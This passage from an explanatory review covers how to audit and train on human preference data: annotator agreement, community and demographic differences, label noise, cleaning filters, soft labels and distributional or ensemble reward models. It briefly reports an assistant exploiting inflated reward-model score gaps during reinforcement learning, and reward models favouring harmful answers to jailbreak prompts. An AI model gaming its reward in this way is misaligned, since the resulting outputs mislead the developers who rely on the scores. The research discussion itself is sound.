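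The models' win rates are better evidence of a difference. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed them by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons and the labels were independent, noise would produce shifts of roughly one point. The two pools therefore probably differ a little, unless a few prolific annotators caused the shifts. Shuffling annotators, rather than individual labels, between the pools could check this.

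Despite this, both groups ranked the six models identically. The ranking also stayed the same under four of the five methods Jha tried for handling split votes. The fifth changed the ranks of four models, but Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the dataset, where the second response won 1.78 times as often as the first. When Jha resampled the pairs, the 95% interval for Kendall's tau between the two groups' rankings ran from 0.867 to 1. A tau of 0.867 corresponds to one pair of models changing places.

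To estimate how far this stability would extend, Jha assumed that a change of annotators shifts the gap between any two models by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two models less than about 4.3 points apart then have at least a 5% chance of swapping. For models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, this gives the chance that at least one changes place:

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance of some change in order |
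|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

The 0.28 doesn't describe MultiPref's own ranking, whose gaps are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha puts the chance of a swap across the 0.8-point gap alone at 38%, so the chance that the ranking changes at all is at least 38%. If the swaps are treated as independent, applying the same formula to all five gaps raises that chance to about 60%.

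Jha also resampled the real pairs and found a change in 28% of the samples. This matches the table, and Jha takes the match as support for extending the table to larger leaderboards. But the resampling used the real, uneven gaps, so the match may be a coincidence. The general point is still sound, because adding models to a leaderboard usually brings neighbours closer together, but the exact probabilities aren't reliable.

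Jha repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different answers on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. They again ranked six models identically. The 8.5% is only about 21 items, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 12%. It is also close to the rate for experts and crowdworkers, although both MT-Bench groups had expertise. This fits with much of the reversal coming from noise or individual differences rather than from the gap between experts and crowdworkers.

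### Which annotators AI judges resemble

Developers often validate an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but the result may depend on which people they hired. Jha had three open-weight models judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The table covers the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference in points (95% interval) |
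|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers. But when Jha included the pairs on which the judges were inconsistent, as the original plan required, the differences fell to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and the intervals for two judges reached zero. An earlier run of the second judge on half as many pairs had also fallen short of the threshold Jha set in advance.

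The cause is unclear. Jha first suggested that noise in the judges' verdicts weakened the effect, but withdrew this because the most consistent judge showed the smallest difference. Developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no information about their training data. The handling of ties might also contribute, because Jha recorded a tie whenever a group's two members disagreed. If experts disagreed with each other more often than crowdworkers did, a judge that seldom called ties would match the experts less often than the crowdworkers, even if it didn't share the crowdworkers' tastes.

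The design of the test mattered more than the choice of annotators. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the judges' choices on 24% to 45% of pairs. When Jha changed only the output format, the same judge gave the same answer on just 47.2% of 500 pairs. A small difference between human groups is hard to interpret when the judge is this inconsistent.

*Whose Gold?* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Jha, who plans to release the code and the judges' outputs only after the paper is accepted for publication. Jha wrote down the decision rules in advance and reported the failed run and the withdrawn explanation, which makes selective reporting less likely. But other researchers need to reproduce the results, preferably with more than two annotators per group and more than six models.

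### Preferences in Reddit communities

Online forums record the preferences of communities that few researchers could recruit. For *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built ComPRed, a dataset with about 1.4 million training comparisons from 187 Reddit communities, covering finance, science, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Following the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, they counted one comment as preferred to another if it had at least twice as many upvotes despite appearing later, since earlier comments have more time to collect votes.

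One set of reward models was trained on the questions and comments alone, and another was trained with the subreddit's name added. If communities had very different tastes, adding the name should improve the models' predictions a lot.

| Topic | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
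| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The community's name improved accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. This may mean that most of what the models could learn applied across communities. If so, it would be important evidence of shared preferences, especially since Kumar and colleagues chose communities they expected to disagree.

But the subreddits discussed similar topics rather than identical questions, so a model can often guess the community from the question. For example, a question about how conservatives should respond to a new law already reveals much about the audience, so adding the subreddit's name helps little. The communities' tastes could therefore differ more than the small improvement suggests. A clearer test would show both models the same question and comments with votes from two subreddits, but the dataset seldom has such cases.

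Kumar and colleagues also trained assistants directly on the comparisons, with and without subreddit names. They had GPT-4 predict which assistant's answer would get more upvotes in the relevant subreddit. GPT-4 picked the assistant trained with names from 55% of the time for gender and sexuality to 62% for history. When they gave that assistant the name of a random subreddit on the same broad topic, its answers beat those it wrote with the correct name only 41% to 48% of the time.

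Giving the assistant the wrong community's name clearly made its answers worse, but this could happen even if the communities had the same tastes. Someone who asks about retirement in a forum for people on ordinary incomes wants different facts from someone who asks in a forum about retiring at 40. An assistant given the wrong name may misunderstand the question, and both communities might agree that its answer is unhelpful.

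On average, people's judgements were similar to GPT-4's, though not in every topic. For 239 questions from eight subreddits, three annotators per question predicted which answer would get more upvotes. They favoured the assistant with the name in 46.5% of judgements and the one without it in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. Allowing for the correlation between judgements of the same question, this lead is only about twice its standard error. The largest gap was in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, but it is based on only 29 questions. The results for history were mixed, even though the advantage there was largest in GPT-4's judgements.

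These annotators were guessing what a community would like. Only 58% of them used the relevant subreddit at least occasionally, and agreement among the annotators was modest (Fleiss's kappa of 0.36). Their answers could partly reflect stereotypes about, for example, what conservatives want to read. Votes from community members would be much stronger evidence.

Stanford Human Preferences allows similar comparisons between subreddits, although Kumar and colleagues say the dataset focuses on communities where people seek knowledge. An auditor could train a reward model on one subreddit and test it on another. Any drop in accuracy would reflect differences in both taste and the questions asked, so the auditor should compare it with the drop between two topics within one subreddit. If the two drops are similar, differences in topic may explain both.

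### Preferences that transfer between forums

If a model trained on one community's votes predicts the choices of people who asked entirely different questions, the two groups probably share some standards. This is stronger evidence than successful prediction between groups that asked similar questions. A failure to predict is hard to interpret, because the difference in questions could explain it.

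In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums: StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. They tested how well each model predicted public votes in Chatbot Arena and how often it chose the correct answer to questions with a checkable solution. They also tested an existing reward model, ArmoRM.

| Training data | Arena votes predicted | Correct answers chosen |
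|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Mathematics section of StackExchange | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 64.3% |

The model trained only on mathematics discussions predicted Arena votes as well as the one trained on all of StackExchange, and slightly better than ArmoRM. Arena users ask about a much wider range of subjects, so the mathematicians' votes must partly reflect preferences that the wider public shares. Wang and colleagues conclude that general preferences can transfer across domains.

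Some of the transfer between communities may come from a shared preference for longer answers. Forum voters tended to favour them, and Wang and colleagues' models learned this quickly. Early in training on StackExchange, a model predicted 82% of votes correctly when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs rose as training continued, while accuracy on the others stayed roughly stable, so the models later learned about more than length. A test on pairs of equal length would show more directly how much of the agreement between communities remains when length is not a factor.

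Reddit's 55.1% is harder to explain. Redditors and Arena users may want different things, but jokes and timing also affect upvotes, and Reddit votes may be a noisier record of what people find helpful. These results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues then trained larger models on about 15 million StackExchange comparisons. More data made the models better at recognising answers that contained errors or missed the point, and the largest model also got better at choosing correct answers in coding and mathematics. The extra data did not make the models better at predicting the preferences of Arena voters, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4. This may be because communities broadly agree about correctness and relevance but differ on matters such as length and formatting. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, whereas both affected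 Arena voters' choices.

To check this, Wang and colleagues adjusted the predictions for length and formatting. The 72-billion-parameter model then predicted Arena votes better than the 7-billion-parameter one, as we would expect if style had hidden part of the agreement. But more forum data still didn't help, so style is not the whole explanation. Other differences in taste may remain, or the votes may be too noisy for the predictions to improve much.

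Training on forum votes first also helped the smaller model predict the preferences of a different group, Arena voters. The model predicted 63.3% of Arena votes after training on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons alone, and 64.9% when it was trained on forum votes first. Forum votes helped less when the model had more ordinary preference data. With about 800,000 comparisons from another dataset, they raised accuracy only from 66.2% to 66.8%.

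### Demographic groups in PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment both allow comparisons between demographic groups. In PRISM, a difference could come from what each group asked, but in Community Alignment an auditor can compare groups on the responses that several users judged.

Verhoeven and colleagues examined which facts predicted whether a reward model would get a person's choices right. They trained the same model on 25 random selections of users to test it on people it had not seen. In PRISM, facts about the participants helped only modestly with this prediction, while knowing which AI model had written each response helped much more. People of all kinds tended to prefer the same models, and the reward model learned to recognise those models' writing.

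This is some evidence of shared preferences. If a small group had very different tastes from everyone else, a reward model with one score per response should predict that group's choices badly, and membership in the group would strongly predict the model's errors. But the analysis could miss two large groups with opposite tastes. If half the people prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the model will do equally badly on both halves, and group membership won't predict where it fails.

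In Community Alignment, less educated users stood out, but this may be because they were recruited separately (see the section on datasets). Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between them and other users in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, so it is less likely that they stood out because they asked different questions. An auditor could look for a few less educated users in the first wave, or more educated ones in the second, and compare people within a wave. If there are too few, only recruiting new participants can determine the cause.

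Verhoeven and colleagues used only the English part of Community Alignment, so they did not compare language communities. The study of robust lotteries in the previous section did compare them, but each language had its own prompts.

Preferences among AI models may vary more by age than by political affiliation or ethnicity. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares models' ranks within each group with their overall ranks. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliations and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries.

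The similar pattern in two countries makes pure chance a less likely explanation. But average shifts can't be negative, so noise alone would produce some movement, especially between closely matched models. Shuffling people's ages and recalculating the average would show how much of the 2.8-place shift to expect from noise. The auditor would also have to check that the age groups discussed similar things, because a model that is good at homework questions could do well among younger users even if everyone judged its answers the same way.

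Surveys of what people say they want avoid the problem of differing conversations, but they don't measure which responses people would choose. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that gender, education and cultural region were the characteristics most consistently associated with people's stated wishes. Men were less likely than others to ask for friendliness or politeness, but someone who doesn't ask for politeness may still prefer the more polite of two responses. An auditor could test this by asking men and women to compare the same pairs of responses, matched for content but differing in tone.

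## Deciding whether to train on the data

The auditor has to decide what to do about the problems that agreement rates, repeat rates and group comparisons reveal in a preference dataset. Extra labels can compensate for random errors, but they can't correct a habit the labelers share or a sample of the wrong people.

### Why noise and narrowness do different harm

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, but one label in five flips at random. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels. If *p* is the true share and *ε* is the chance of a flip,

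$$\text{recorded share}-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Random label flips shrink every lead by the same factor, and they can't reverse a lead unless more than half the labels flip. If 20% of the labels flip, each lead shrinks to 60% of its true size. The number of labels needed to detect a small lead is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so near-even pairs need about 2.8 (1/0.6²) times as many labels.

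| Labels flipped at random | An 80% preference appears as | Labels needed for near-even pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 62% | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 56% | 25 times as many |

Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer do more harm than random errors. Suppose 55% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but hurried annotators pick the longer one for a fifth of the labels without reading either. The shorter answer's share falls to 0.8 × 55% = 44%, so the labels favor the longer answer. Random flips at the same rate would have left the shorter answer's share at 53%. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same annotators would only give a more precise estimate of 44%.

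A narrow sample also changes what the reward model learns, even if everyone in it answers carefully. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of customers have high incomes and income decides every choice, responses that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons. Collecting more choices from the same customers won't change that, even if many low-income students later use the chatbot.

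Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that standard training ranks responses correctly by their average value if the random variation in people's judgements is independent and follows the same distribution for every response. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because low-income students value the information far more than other students.

### How noisy labels affect the trained assistant

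Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much a model's performance falls as its preference labels get worse. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model, T5-Large, summarised Reddit posts and replied to users, and the reward model labelled the better response in each pair. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels, then trained the small model on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than the untrained model's.

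When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the table above, where the number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the model worse.

Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of error that mostly affect close pairs. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. Keeping only pairs on which the large model was at least 80% confident improved the results for errors on close pairs, even though it discarded over half the data. It didn't help with uniform flips, which are just as common among confident pairs. The filter used the scores that defined the correct labels, and a real developer doesn't have those scores.

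The paper cites noise rates of 20% to 40% in real preference data, but these rates include any disagreement with a reference, such as an expert's label. Some of that disagreement may reflect different preferences rather than mistakes, so a developer can't use a 30% disagreement rate to predict how much worse the assistant will be. The paper's models are also old and small by current standards.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, tested reward models that score single responses rather than pairs. They turned the ratings in three datasets into high or low labels, then flipped some of the training labels but none of the test labels. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labels with the model's predictions for similar responses. It can leave a set fraction of the labels unmatched, so training ignores those that fit worst. It worked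 best when the share of labels it kept was close to the share that were correct.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the method cut the mean squared error of the reward model's predictions from 0.089 to 0.057. The best of 15 existing methods reached 0.062. The method also cut the error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer and from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI models.

The researchers then used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train assistants. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on three safety tests rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. Most of these gains are small, so a large improvement in a reward model's accuracy may not improve the assistant much.

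Pan and colleagues also ran an automatic error finder on common datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of Stanford Human Preferences, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer. These percentages are not verified error rates. HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences record which response was preferred, and a preferred response can still be poor if the other was worse. A tool that judges responses one at a time would probably flag many such labels even when the annotators were right.

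### Which cleaning methods work

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets with each method and trained Llama 3 8B on the results with DPO. They then scored the trained models' responses with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

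| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove labels least supported by reward models trained on the same data | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
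| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing labels by majority vote of six public reward models gave the highest score on every dataset. The method raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm and, with other base models, in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and model. Those five failures were all on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, so a developer can't assume that cleaning will help.

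Removing suspect labels usually worked better than reversing them. Five methods had both versions, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee flagged and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings or requests for product descriptions that included no product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so reversing the label doesn't help. Some of the flagged labels were also correct to begin with.

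The benchmark's other measure is the share of comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, in which the model trained on cleaned data beat or tied the model trained on uncleaned data. It is easy to misread because two identical models would score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, every cleaning method scored at least 58%, although ten of the 13 lowered the average reward. Each score is also based on only 200 prompts, which gives a margin of error of six or seven points.

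For two methods, the researchers tried removing 10% to 40% of the data. They concluded that removing 20% to 30% worked best, but the average reward was highest at 10% in four of the eight tests. These results suggest how much data to try removing, but they don't show how noisy a dataset can be before it becomes unusable.

The researchers also used reward models for both the cleaning and the scoring. If these models share a bias towards a certain style, cleaning will favour that style and the scores will rise, whether or not people like the responses more. The researchers had people check some of GPT-4o's verdicts and found high agreement, but the check covered 50 prompts from one dataset. They acknowledge that, without a known set of correct labels, they can't tell how many good labels the methods removed.

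### How filtering removes minority views

A filter can improve average scores by deleting the evidence that people disagree. Suppose annotators label 1,000 pairs once each, always choosing between a concise and a detailed answer, and 600 labels favour the concise one. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score concise answers higher. If a developer then removes every label that contradicts the model's scores, all 400 labels favouring detailed answers disappear, and the remaining data show a unanimous preference for concise ones.

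Keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree has a similar effect. Suppose five people judge each pair, and each vote has a 60% chance of going to the concise answer over the detailed one. All five choose the concise answer on 7.8% of pairs and the detailed one on 1.0%, so the concise answer is preferred in 88% of the pairs that are kept.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend dropping pairs whose two responses have similar scores. To test whether the score gap indicates reliability, they had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for over half, and it agreed with the original label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, it agreed less than half the time. The researchers report that filtering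 led to better assistants. But the test used only one AI judge, so it can't show whether the people who gave the removed labels were careless or had different preferences.

Before deleting labels, an auditor should ask a sample of the annotators who gave them to judge the same pairs again, since those who repeat their choices probably hold a minority view. If the dataset records annotators' groups, the auditor should also compare the share of labels each group would lose. If a filter removes 10% of one group's labels and 30% of another's, it changes whose preferences the reward model learns.

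### Where to add labels when data are thin

Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating one pair's vote share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 labels if the true share is 50% and 62 if it is 80%. Training a reward model doesn't require that precision, so if the only problem is too little data, labeling new pairs is usually a better use of the budget than relabeling old ones.

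Uncertainty estimates can help a developer choose those pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to produce them. One common method adds a set of small, separately trained scoring heads to a language model and uses the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty. Suppose the heads give response A a score of 1.0 ± 0.5 and response B a score of 0.2 ± 0.5. The gap could be from −0.2 to 1.8, so the predicted chance that people prefer A ranges from 45% to 86%. A new label on this pair would teach the model more than one on a pair it predicts with confidence.

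The heads share one language model, so adding more takes little extra compute. *RewardUQ* found that the language model's size and starting point affected the results most, and it recommends starting from a model already trained to score responses. The uncertainty estimated from the heads comes from limited data, so it doesn't measure disagreement among annotators.

### Training on vote shares

Soft labels are the simplest way to keep disagreement in the training data. If three of four annotators choose A, the developer trains on a label of 75% instead of recording a win for A, so the model learns a score gap that predicts a 75% preference for A. For a Bradley-Terry model, this is equivalent to training on all four votes separately. Soft labels add almost no compute to training, but with four labels per pair instead of one, the same labeling budget covers only a quarter as many pairs.

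Fang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both kinds of label. With HelpSteer3, soft labels gave slightly higher accuracy on two benchmarks. With MultiPref, they lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but raised it from 57.1% to 59.3% on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

The difference was clearer when the researchers used the MultiPref reward models to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They scored the assistant's responses during training with a stronger reward model. Response quality soon fell with the majority-label model but held up longer with the soft-label model, probably because majority labels create large score gaps on pairs that people disagree about, and the assistant learns to exploit those gaps. People still need to confirm the result, since the responses were scored by another reward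 model.

### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the model predict a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The chance that A beats B is then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Both can train on ordinary comparisons with one label per pair.

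The researchers summarise the result as *r*², the variance of the mean scores divided by that variance plus the average variance within responses. It is 1 if every response has a single fixed score, and it falls as the ranges widen. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other. The first version gave an *r*² of 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined figure reflects the conflict between the two labelling standards, although the model had no information about which standard applied to which pair.

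*r*² is most useful for comparing parts of a dataset with the same version of the model, and for finding responses with wide ranges that people should then read. You can't tell the cause from a low *r*², because random errors also widen the ranges. A fixed threshold wouldn't work either, because the second version of the model gave 0.63 on the same helpfulness data.

A developer can also train the assistant on the low end of each range. Suppose one response has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The second has the higher mean, but its first percentile is −0.8, compared with 0.5 for the first. A cautious developer would therefore choose the first.

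Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. With the second version of their method, the rate was 32.1% using average scores and 13.4% using the first percentile. Using the first percentile also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. This caution makes sense for safety, but for questions of taste it would penalise any response that some people love and others dislike, and push the assistant towards bland answers.

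The low-bar and high-bar labels described earlier determine the absolute size of these ranges. When Fang and colleagues added such labels from an AI judge to MultiPref, RewardBench accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, but accuracy on human preferences rose only from 57.7% to 58.2%. Much of the RewardBench gain may therefore come from information about good answers that was already in the judge model.

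### Training several reward models

A set of reward models can represent disagreement that a single score per response can't. Halpern and colleagues call a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of models that prefer A matches the share of people who do. If 60% of people prefer A, models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher.

The researchers build the set one model at a time. The first model learns from the vote shares. They then calculate the difference between its predictions and the votes, train a second model on that difference, and adjust the weights of both. They repeat this until extra models stop helping. The method needs several labels per pair but no information about who gave them.

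The researchers trained sets of up to eight models, based on Llama 3 8B, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, OpenAI's summarisation comparisons and a dataset with AI-generated preferences. On new prompts, sets of two to four models were enough to match the votes better than any single model that always picks a winner could. Gains tapered off at around six models.

A model that always picks the more popular response is an easy baseline to beat. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, that model has a squared error of 0.16, while a single Bradley-Terry model could predict 60% and have no error. But an assistant trained on the Bradley-Terry scores would still learn to favour A. With several reward models, a developer can train several assistants and let users choose between them, show more than one answer, or pick an answer at random in proportion to the reward models' weights.

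Each reward model and each assistant requires another round of training. The models also don't correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of preferences produce the same votes. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing models that represent extreme views reduces accuracy only slightly, which helps developers exclude dangerous ones. But a developer has to decide which views count as extreme, and these could include a small minority's reasonable preference.

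### Correcting a narrow sample

If the annotators differ from the intended users, the developer can recruit people from missing groups or give more weight to labels from underrepresented ones. Weighting costs less but reduces precision. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labels come from younger people and 100 from older people, but the users are split evenly. Each older person's label then needs nine times the weight of a younger person's, and the 1,000 labels give only about as much precision as 360 from a balanced sample. Weighting also can't represent a group that supplied no labels.

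Separate reward models make sense when groups want different answers and the assistant can tell which group's answer a user wants. Halpern and colleagues warn that this approach treats each group as having one stable set of preferences, although people with the same background often disagree. Small groups may also have too few labels to train a model. In ComPRed, even the names of Reddit communities improved predictions by at most 1.2 points, although these names should be informative about the communities' members.

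Splitting the data by kind of question can work better than splitting it by kind of person. In the jailbreak test, a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at predicting which answer was more helpful. A developer who keeps the two sets of labels apart can use the harmlessness labels for dangerous requests and the helpfulness labels for ordinary ones, rather than relying on one score for both.

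### A decision table

None of these studies gives an agreement rate, repeat rate or noise level at which preference data become unfit for training. The same number can mean different things for different questions. If two annotators agree on only 60% of arithmetic answers, something has gone wrong, but the same rate for poems may reflect taste. Whether the data are suitable also depends on the intended users, because labels from nurses may suit an assistant for nurses but not one for patients.

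| What the tests show | Most likely cause | What to do | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree, repeat their choices and choose alike across groups | No serious problem for these users | Train on the data | A habit shared by everyone tested stays hidden |
| The same, but confidence-based top-choice sets are large or the reward model is uncertain | Too few labels | Label more pairs, starting where the model is least certain | Annotation |
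| Low agreement and low repeat rates, with errors in both directions | Random errors | Clarify the instructions, remove or recheck suspect labels, or collect more | Removal can delete minority views |
| Errors that lean one way | A shared habit | Relabel under conditions that prevent the habit | More labels of the same kind reinforce it |
| Low agreement but high repeat rates | Stable disagreement | Keep every vote; use soft labels, score ranges or several reward models | Several labels per pair; extra training |
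| Groups choose differently on the same pairs | Community-specific preferences | Match the sample to the users, or train separate models | Recruitment; small groups supply little data |
| Only one group has labelled the data | Unknown | Have a second group judge a sample before wider use | Recruitment |

Different kinds of question in one dataset can belong in different rows, so it is better to test them separately.

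### An invented dataset

Suppose a public library service wants to train an assistant and has 20,000 comparisons with one label each. About 12,000 concern factual questions and 8,000 concern help with writing letters. The annotators were 40 university students, but half of the library's users are over 50.

The service draws 400 pairs of each kind at random. A second student judges each pair, and the original annotator judges it again two weeks later with the responses in reverse order.

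| Kind of question | Two students agree | Same student repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 80% | 81% |
| Letters | 60% | 85% |

On factual questions, students disagree with themselves almost as often as with each other, which suggests errors. Librarians check 200 of these labels and find 24 mistakes, 20 of which favour the longer response. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 checks, so the students probably share a bias toward longer responses. The longer response is correct in half of the 200 pairs, but the students choose it in 58%.

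More labels from the same students would still teach the reward model to favour longer responses. Removing labels that conflict with other reward models' scores would take little work, but those models may favour longer responses too. The service therefore has librarians recheck the roughly 7,000 factual labels that favour the longer response. If the sample is typical, this will correct about five sixths of the mistakes.

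The students mostly repeat their own choices on letters but often disagree with each other, so deleting disputed labels would discard real preferences. The service recruits 40 library users over 50 to judge the same sample. On factual questions, the older users agree with the students about as often as the students agree among themselves. But on letters, the students choose the more informal response 65% of the time and the older users 35%. The service shuffles the annotators between the groups thousands of times and almost never gets a gap this large.

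If users are split evenly by age, the two preferences cancel out, and a single reward model should favour neither style overall. A model trained on the students' labels would favour informal letters. The service could add labels from older users until the sample is balanced, but an assistant that is indifferent to style would still give many people a style they don't want. The service therefore has two students and two older users judge each of 2,000 new pairs, which takes 8,000 labels. It uses the vote shares to train one reward model for formal letters and one for informal ones. The assistant asks each user which style they want, because the age groups' preferences overlap too much for it to guess from age.

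If the service were building the assistant only for university students, it would still need to correct the factual labels. But it could train directly on the 8,000 letter labels, because the students who gave them would be much like the assistant's users.
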